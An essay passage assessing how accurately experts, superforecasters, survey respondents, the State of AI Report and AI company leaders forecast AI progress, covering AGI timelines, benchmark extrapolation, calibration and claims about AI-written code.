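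Some of the panel's unresolved forecasts may turn out to be too early. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The superforecasters expected 2% and 8%. Human drivers still provide nearly all rides, so the superforecasters may well be more accurate.

### An AGI date that depends on a vote

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in spring 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

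The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' figures therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or roughly 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it is several years later than 2050.

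The panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2032 but doesn't expect a majority to agree until 2036 should answer 2036. The vote could come too early if panelists were easily impressed, but it seems more likely to come late. The institute has committed to only three years of surveys, so nobody knows who will be voting in 2050.

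No short list of tests captures everything people mean by AGI, and letting a panel decide avoids that problem. Metaculus backdates AGI to its first public description, so the date doesn't depend on how long the judges take. The 2022 tournament had relied on a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One question was whether he would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

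Forecasts of a vote are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute asked what share of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", and Murphy and colleagues described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that a quarter of the others will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, even if that panelist rules out a majority for "rapid". The institute later reworded the result.

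### The milestones of 2016 and 2022

Surveys of AI researchers go back further. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. He judged their date for the history essay, 2023, exactly right.

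A stricter count of the dates he lists gives eight forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. Three of the eight milestones arrived no more than a year after the forecast date, and the other five had still not arrived. The six late forecasts all named 2026 for milestones that AI reached in 2021 or 2022. By either count, the survey shows no strong bias toward early or late dates, at least for the milestones that could be graded by then.

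In summer 2022, Grace put the same questions to 740 people, only 45 of whom had answered in 2016, and this group's forecasts were far worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than their median dates and none had arrived on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had happened before the survey. For example, an AI called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 did not expect an AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, although respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

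If experts can overlook an achievement in their own field for three years, a majority of the panel may also take a while to notice AGI, or at least to agree on it in a vote.

Alexander's explanation is that respondents judge how hard a task sounds and express this as a number of years. If they had a particular year in mind, the median date would have stayed the same between the two surveys, apart from changes due to news. If they always gave the same delay, it would have moved by six years. The median change was three years, halfway between the two. In 2016, several years was a good estimate for a "medium-hard" task. By 2022 the same estimate was too long, because many such tasks were months away or already done.

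Question wording also affected the answers. In 2016 the median date was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation. Respondents who had worked out their dates from evidence would probably not have answered two such similar questions so differently.

### Mathematics

Researchers were furthest off about mathematics. In 2016 their median date for AI proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054.

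In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that the AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, it took less than two years, while the median researcher had expected a wait of about 30. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

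The expert panel did somewhat better, partly because it was surveyed later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

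Low forecasters often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At a steady rate of one solution per 25 years, the chance of another would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The panel's first two figures are almost the same as the first two here. Whether or not the experts did this calculation, they gave AI about the same chance of a solution in the next five years as human mathematicians' past record would suggest for anyone. This outside view was a poor guide once AI, as well as people, could solve open problems.

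Some forecasters also had a technical reason for giving low figures. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so a panelist who thought the question depended on an award might have given a low figure while expecting an earlier proof. Others argued that AI could only recombine known techniques. One cited a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

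High forecasters cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had predicted in January 2025 that his company, working with mathematicians, would solve a Millennium problem (he meant Navier–Stokes) within eighteen months. Many low forecasters ignored this prediction or dismissed it as company publicity. If OpenAI's solution holds up, the prediction was a much better guide than the surveys, because the solution came only about two months after his deadline, although from a different company.

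Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities made the same distinction, and it was reasonable at the time. If someone gives an event a 7% or 10% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't prove they were badly calibrated. The problem is that so many of the surprises about AI abilities were in the same direction.

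### Why the forecasts were too slow

One mistake was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. On the simplest such curve, the logistic curve, the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor each month, where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the share of problems solved. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does one from 10% to 18% or from 50% to 67%. Todd admits that he hadn't fully appreciated this. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will forecast much too slow a rise.

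The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, shortly before the panel made its first forecasts. The table extends a straight line and a logistic curve through those two points to show how much the choice of curve affects the extrapolation.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34% | 50% | 77% |
| Logistic curve | 77% | 98% | Almost 100% |
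| Median expert | 31% | Not asked | 55% |
| Result | 40% | 94% | Not yet due |

The logistic curve was far too high for 2025 but nearly right for September 2026. The straight line was fairly close at first and then much too low. Two data points are too few to choose confidently between the curves, and a cautious forecaster might have chosen a forecast between them.

But the median expert's forecast was below even the straight line, and by the end of 2027 the gap was more than 20 points. Misreading the curve can't explain this, so many panelists must have expected progress to slow down. Low forecasters commonly argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat end of the S-curve. A logistic curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so with scores at 19%, they could be right only if AI was never going to score much above 38%.

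The panel's METR forecasts imply a similar slowdown. The median expert expected the time horizon to more than double in the eight months to the end of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours. But the experts' median date for a horizon of 8 hours was 2030, so they expected the next increase of about the same proportion to take up to four years. The superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

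Forecasters had reason to expect slower growth, because AI had started improving faster in 2024 and nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. Todd says many of his early forecasts were halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. This is sensible when the two trends are equally plausible, but the forecast will be too slow if the faster trend continues. He writes that he had corrected both this and his mistake about benchmark curves by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

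The participants in the 2022 tournament were even more cautious about growth in training spending and improvements in algorithms. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and experts expected 6–20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Over three years, spending would grow to 1.4 times its starting level at 11% a year, 2.4 times at 34% and 7 times at 91%. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve by 23–58% a year, compared with at least 62% in Epoch AI's estimates. Developers improve AI by spending more on training and by finding better algorithms, so anyone who expected both to grow this slowly would also have expected low test scores.

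## AI forecasts made one year ahead

The expert panel's worst misses were forecasts for 2027 and 2030. A prediction that AGI will arrive next year covers a much shorter period. Two yearly exercises show how accurately people forecast one year ahead, though almost all of their questions are about smaller events than the arrival of AGI.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project ran a survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most respondents were fairly new to the field. Epoch AI analysed the results and found that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four in five of those had five years or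 less.

The forecasters also expected human-level AI soon. Half gave a date of 2030 or earlier for machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and nine in ten gave a date by 2040. If excitement about AI leads people to overestimate how much progress will happen in one year, this group should have overestimated it.

The table compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, scored so that 1 matches an expert's reference solution. SWE-bench Verified tests AI on real software bugs, Cybench on cybersecurity competition tasks and OSWorld on simple computer chores. Revenue is the combined December figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, multiplied by twelve. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. Some respondents also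 gave an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the result.

| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
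| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. All five scores rose a great deal during the year, and the median forecast was within 13 points on every percentage benchmark except Cybench. Only the SWE-bench forecast was too high. These results don't fit Todd's verdict that almost everyone underestimated AI, at least for benchmarks and people who already expected fast progress.

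The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only by chance, because the earlier forecasts were too low and the later ones too high. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median made afterwards about 10 points too high, so the two medians were roughly 10% and 50%. The later group had also started from too high a number, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was 18.7%.

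The two largest underestimates, for Cybench and revenue, also started from poor baseline figures. The organisers gave respondents a best Cybench score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72%, halving the error.

The starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, was also out of date because it relied on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew 4.8 times in a year. The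 survey's background notes even mentioned that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion for 2025 as a whole, which implied a higher annualised rate by December for that company alone.

Respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Some had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Their error is a small example of salience bias, since people who think about AI every day may overestimate how much other people think about it.

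The survey also asked whether AI would reach higher levels on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both happened. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was 30%, and that question's resolution is disputed even though OpenAI had published written criteria for each level. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that it could not be resolved because OpenAI had replaced the scale, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes. If it counts as a yes, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but the score improves to 0.14 if the question is left out.

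### Short and long timelines scored alike

Epoch AI divided the respondents into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. On the AI research benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good.

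People with short timelines tended to expect higher benchmark scores than people with longer timelines, but they were not clearly more or less accurate. Several of the best-known short-timeline forecasters did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three staff members who shared their names: Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, where both expected faster progress than occurred.

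According to the same post, one might "naively" conclude that human-level AI is on track for 2030, since the group was about right on benchmarks. The word "naively" is needed because people who expect human-level AI around 2045 may have forecast the year's scores just as well as people who expect it around 2030. If so, the scores give someone who began the year thinking the two dates equally likely no reason to move toward either.

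Two people can agree on every benchmark forecast and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about what a high benchmark score means for real work, which a survey of next year's scores can't settle.

### Forecasts for 2026, graded early

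The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, and its forecasts resolve at the end of December. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher now at METR who came third in the 2025 survey, graded a separate set of forecasts in January 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra found that the benchmark forecasts had mostly been too high and that the revenue forecast of $17 billion had been much too low.

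Cotra named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status on 13 August, which Cotra judged with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task given about 80% | Done? | Task given about 20% | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player at a complex new game | No |
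| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Nearly | Make a film that could pass as a festival entry | No |
| Making games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | No |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably |

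If Cotra was well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. AI had proved enough new results for the mathematics paper, but several people thought it couldn't yet explain them well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected.

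Cotra's forecast for software was further off. In January, the longest task that AI could complete half the time took a person 4 hours 49 minutes, by METR's measure. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, a fivefold increase in a year. Within two months Cotra considered this much too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). The median had seemed bold, and several people whose judgement Cotra respected had thought the January forecasts too optimistic.

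Cotra also estimated the chances of much larger events within a year, giving 10% to AI that could do nearly all of the leading company's AI research without its technical staff, and 5% to AI that outperforms the world's best expert in any field. No company had announced either by early December, which is consistent with those low odds. The 5% estimate is notable because it came from someone who expected rapid progress and still underestimated it.

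### Sixty-nine predictions from the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report includes predictions every year, and the investor Nathan Benaich published its ninth edition on 8 October 2026. In the launch post, *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) recalls three past predictions, all of them correct. The full record is more mixed, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025.

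The State of AI Report (2026) explains how it grades its own predictions. Each prediction should name an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. The following year, Benaich's team grades it and publishes a one-line reason. A "partial" means that the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because the event was smaller than predicted or involved a different company. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, and 57% if each partial counts as half a point.

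In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean analysis of the report, Jason Lee points out that the rule also requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, not just the easiest. This probably helps explain why the 2025 predictions had only two full hits, the fewest of any year, with five partials and three misses. One 2025 prediction was that a film made with AI would win major audience praise and cause a backlash. An AI short won a public vote and a cinema chain then refused to show it, but the short did not win broad praise, so the prediction counted as a partial hit.

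Earlier grades were sometimes more generous. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It graded this a hit because a Google model reached 89.53% with 475 million parameters, but that model missed both conditions, since it had about a fifth of the original 2.44 billion parameters. Benaich's team promises never to edit a prediction after publication, but according to the scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened one about a large AI company acquiring a chip company to "acquires or builds". The team graded it a hit partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising money. Changing both hits to partials would lower the strict success rate from 48% to 45%.

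The rate depends heavily on the subject. The table covers all 69 predictions and gives partials half a point in the last column.

| Subject | Hits | Partials | Misses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Other subjects | 7 | 2 | 5 | 57% |

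Benaich's team predicted what researchers and companies would build more accurately than what governments and dealmakers would do. Several of the failed hardware predictions were about deals. In 2021, for example, the team predicted that a large company would buy one of five named chip start-ups, but no large company did. The number of predictions is small, and grading a few differently would change how the subjects rank. But the pattern makes sense, because a takeover depends on a few people agreeing on a price before the deadline, while many laboratories can independently reach a research result.

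The success rate also depends on how likely the predicted events were. At least five of the 69 predictions were that something would stay much the same or not happen, such as that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Four were hits and one was a partial hit. Predictions of specific new events succeed less often because most such events are unlikely in any one year, so a 48% success rate could reflect considerable skill. Nobody can measure how much, because the report doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, including "AGI 2027".

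Benaich's team thinks its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. That was a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. That was also a miss when graded, but it later came true.

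These examples suggest an early bias, but like Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000, a list of predictions omits events that arrived sooner than the forecasters imagined. None of the nine predictions made in 2022 was about a chatbot reaching a mass audience, though ChatGPT launched that November. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast quantities, so their answers could be too high or too low, and most were too low.

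### Ranges that cannot all be right

*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) looks further ahead, to 2027 and 2030, though one of its results was available immediately. It asked readers roughly 30 questions, on subjects including laundry robots, the value of the leading AI companies and the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. Half the questions asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

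One question was what share of the other participants the best publicly available AI would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Answers to such a question can be graded before the result is known. Suppose ten people each give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Four say 50–79%, three say 80–94% and three say 95–100%. Because these ranges don't overlap, at least six of the ten people will be wrong whatever the result.

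Carlini found the same thing in the real replies, where no possible answer fell inside more than half the ranges. Readers could have made sure their range included the right answer by giving 0–100%, but few did. Both readers who expected AGI soon and readers who thought language models would never be useful gave narrow ranges.

The question isn't due until 2027, but some forecasts can be graded now because it is about the best result so far, which can rise but not fall. In February 2025 Carlini thought that OpenAI's o3 would probably beat at least 90% of contestants, and OpenAI released the model to the public that spring. If Carlini was right about o3, every range that ended below 90% is already wrong. As with the expert panel's forecasts, early grading can identify only the forecasts that predicted too little progress.

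Psychologists have known about such narrow ranges for decades. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy separate three habits that earlier studies had often confused: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly thinking oneself better than others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. They call the third habit overprecision. Carlini's readers showed it, and Carlini used the usual test for it. In the studies Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges typically contain the right answer less than half the time. The other two habits depend on how hard the task is. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their score but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the reverse is true.

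A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the answer half the time would need to make them about 2.4 times as wide, assuming errors follow a bell curve around a correct midpoint. Under that assumption, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the midpoint, and a 50% range extends 0.67. For a date of AGI, a range of 2027 to 2032 would widen from five years to about twelve.

The AI Digest respondents did much better. Across all seven questions in the table, 77% of their 80% ranges contained the result. They had the advantage of a deadline only a year away, a starting value for each question and plenty of background information. Ranges were also optional, and the third or so of respondents who gave them may have been the most careful. But calibration varied widely by question. The ranges were slightly too wide for three of the benchmarks and much too narrow for revenue, the question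 closest to AI's effect on the economy. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the result.

### From benchmark scores to transformative effects

Someone forecasting a benchmark result starts from a known score and has to judge how far it will move in a year. No such score exists for AGI or for effects comparable with the industrial revolution. Forecasters also have to judge whether a high score on a narrow test will carry over to ordinary work, and the evidence so far is that it often does so only in part.

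Software is the best case for AI because tests can check code automatically. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), an account of a different report with a similar name, gives the best score on SWE-bench Verified as 96% in October 2026, up from 4% in late 2023. The survey's forecast of 88% was therefore too early by less than a year. But when METR asked the software's maintainers to review AI fixes that had passed the tests, they would have rejected about half. A forecaster who predicted the score exactly could therefore still have overestimated the number of usable fixes by a factor of two.

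Use inside companies has lagged further behind. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026), Stanford's yearly AI Index found that businesses' adoption of AI agents was below 10% in nearly every department. It also found productivity gains of 14–26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or negative effects on tasks that need more judgement.

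Revenue is the main evidence against the view that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness. Forecasters who were right about benchmark scores underestimated sales by almost half, whereas one would expect them to have overestimated sales if the benchmarks were misleading. Customers also increased their spending nearly fivefold in a year, which they presumably wouldn't have done if AI only did well in tests. Even so, the $30.4 billion in revenue is only about a thousandth of the yearly output of the US economy. Revenue could keep beating forecasts for several years before AI had effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

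The measurable milestones may also overstate AI's progress. Cotra chose the tasks for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI because developers can train and test on them. For this reason, Cotra didn't automatically raise the odds of full research automation when the smaller milestones came early. Organising a wedding was among the tasks AI was furthest from completing in August. Frontier models have the expertise for it, but it also requires months of reliable judgement and dealing with many different people, as most jobs do.

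## Near dates from the heads of AI companies

The yearly surveys mostly asked about test scores, but the heads of AI companies have predicted that AI will soon do whole kinds of work, and have given dates. Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all made such forecasts since 2024, and most of the deadlines have passed. News reports often left out a "may" or widened the claim, so judging the forecasts fairly requires going back to what each of them said.

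### Smarter than any person

In April 2024 Musk told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", which he called a guess. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) notes that he had previously expected AGI in 2029. In the same interview he defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years", according to *Musk predicts AI smarter than the smartest human by next year* (Otago Daily Times). The first statement implies a date around the end of 2025, while the second allows until spring 2026.

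Both dates passed without such a system. The breadth of a 2025 chatbot's knowledge is a weak defense of the forecasts, because chatbots already knew more than any person in April 2024, when Musk thought such a system was more than a year away. A better defense is that by autumn 2026 AI was solving mathematical problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, but this covers only one subject and came too late.

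At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. The first forecast is almost impossible to get wrong because of the "might", so the second, which runs to the end of 2027, is the one to grade. In April 2024 Musk expected a wait of about 20 months, and in January 2026, 21 months later, he expected a wait of at most 23 months. His predicted dates for self-driving cars moved later in the same way.

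### Most of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast at a March 2025 event, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Programmers, he said, would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. He gave no probability for either date, but expressed "70 or 80 percent confidence" in a longer-range forecast that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that people can do remotely.

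He also didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere. A photo caption in the article left out the "may" from his twelve-month prediction, though the text quoted it.

On that broad reading, the forecast clearly failed. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* puts AI's share of new code at about 25% at Google in late 2024 and roughly 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025. The Google figure predates the forecast, and companies measure this share differently, but a rise from 30% to 90% across the industry by September 2025 isn't plausible.

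Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* is the most careful grading of the forecast, and it uses the most generous scope, Anthropic alone. About seven months after the forecast, AI was writing roughly 50% of the code that the company's staff merged into shared programs. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share might also have been near 90% if one counted all useful code, including scripts run once and thrown away, but few people would understand "the code" that way.

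Amodei nevertheless told the software executive Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, which was the answer journalists reported. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic would actually need 9 to 15 months from the original forecast, which may have been about right. In January 2026, ten months after the forecast, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to the Observer. But this was another informal remark, and an Anthropic employee had claimed 90% at a conference the previous autumn, when the true figure was closer to half.

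The size of the error depends on how sure Amodei was. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 35% chance of taking longer than six, which would make the miss only mild evidence of overconfidence. A Redwood Research writer who had expected the miss claimed a little over one "bit" of credit from Amodei under a log score, which means having given the miss slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did.

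Even a 90% share of code written by AI is a weaker measure of output than it seems, because AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so people produce more of it. The same post guessed that engineers at that point would be less than twice as productive. One reader found this guess surprisingly low, since staff remain responsible for the quality of the code they merge.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei extended his forecast from writing code to the whole job of a software engineer. He said "I think, I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from AI doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. The Observer reported that he had "projected" this for the industry, leaving out "might" and "I don't know". The 12 months end in January 2027. Amodei's evidence was that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer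 wrote code and only edited what the model produced, which is still some way from a model doing the whole job.

### Agents and interns

In January 2025 Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he didn't say when. In the next sentence, he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* merged the two sentences into a forecast of AGI in 2025, which he had not made.

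Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, notes that OpenAI's chief product officer promised soon afterwards that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Such agents did badly. Web browsers with built-in agents struggled to find users, and a trial of shopping through ChatGPT at Walmart was disappointing, according to the Observer. Agents that wrote code did far better. If AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by autumn 2025, it had arguably changed the output of at least one company, and Altman had said only that the "first" agents might do so.

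In June 2025 Altman described the year differently, saying it had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". That was true, but it concerned what agents can do, whereas the January forecast was about what companies produce. In the same post he forecast that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could figure out "novel insights", and he was right, as AI's new mathematical results show.

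In October 2025, Altman announced OpenAI's goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his caveat, "We may totally fail at this goal".

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In January the typical OpenAI researcher had made only modest use of coding agents, but by mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human labor.

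Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The measurements also don't quite match the definition. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI's definition allows this, because an intern works "under human direction". OpenAI probably met the goal as defined, but outsiders can't check.

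### One company or the whole economy

The grades depend most of all on how widely one applies each statement. The table gives both readings.

| Statement | Due | Hedge | At a leading AI company | Across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any person | End of 2025 or spring 2026 | "my guess", "probably" | Missed | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025: agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | "may" | Arguably met, in software | Missed |
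| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code | September 2025 | "I think" | Missed, but probably met within months | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025: essentially all code | March 2026 | "may" | Met, if Anthropic's figure is right | Probably missed |
| OpenAI, October 2025: research intern | September 2026 | "may totally fail" | Met, on OpenAI's definition | Does not apply |
| Amodei, January 2026: most of a software engineer's job | July 2026 to January 2027 | "I don't know", "might" | Open | Open, but very unlikely |
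| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | "might", for 2026 only | Open | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's 2025 date, Amodei's 90% figure and Altman's forecast about agents as missed. The only hit among its five settled forecasts is AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which probably include the least careful ones, and "missed" is a harsh grade for a forecast that something "may" happen.

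Todd judges the company leaders much less harshly. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that the leaders were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He concluded that anyone who assumed that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the time company leaders forecast by one to three. The company readings in the table fit the rule fairly well. By those readings, what Amodei expected in 3 to 6 months took roughly 9 to 15, and what OpenAI expected in 11 months took 11. Amodei's latest forecast is for AI to do most of a software engineer's job, and the rule puts that between July 2026 and January 2029.

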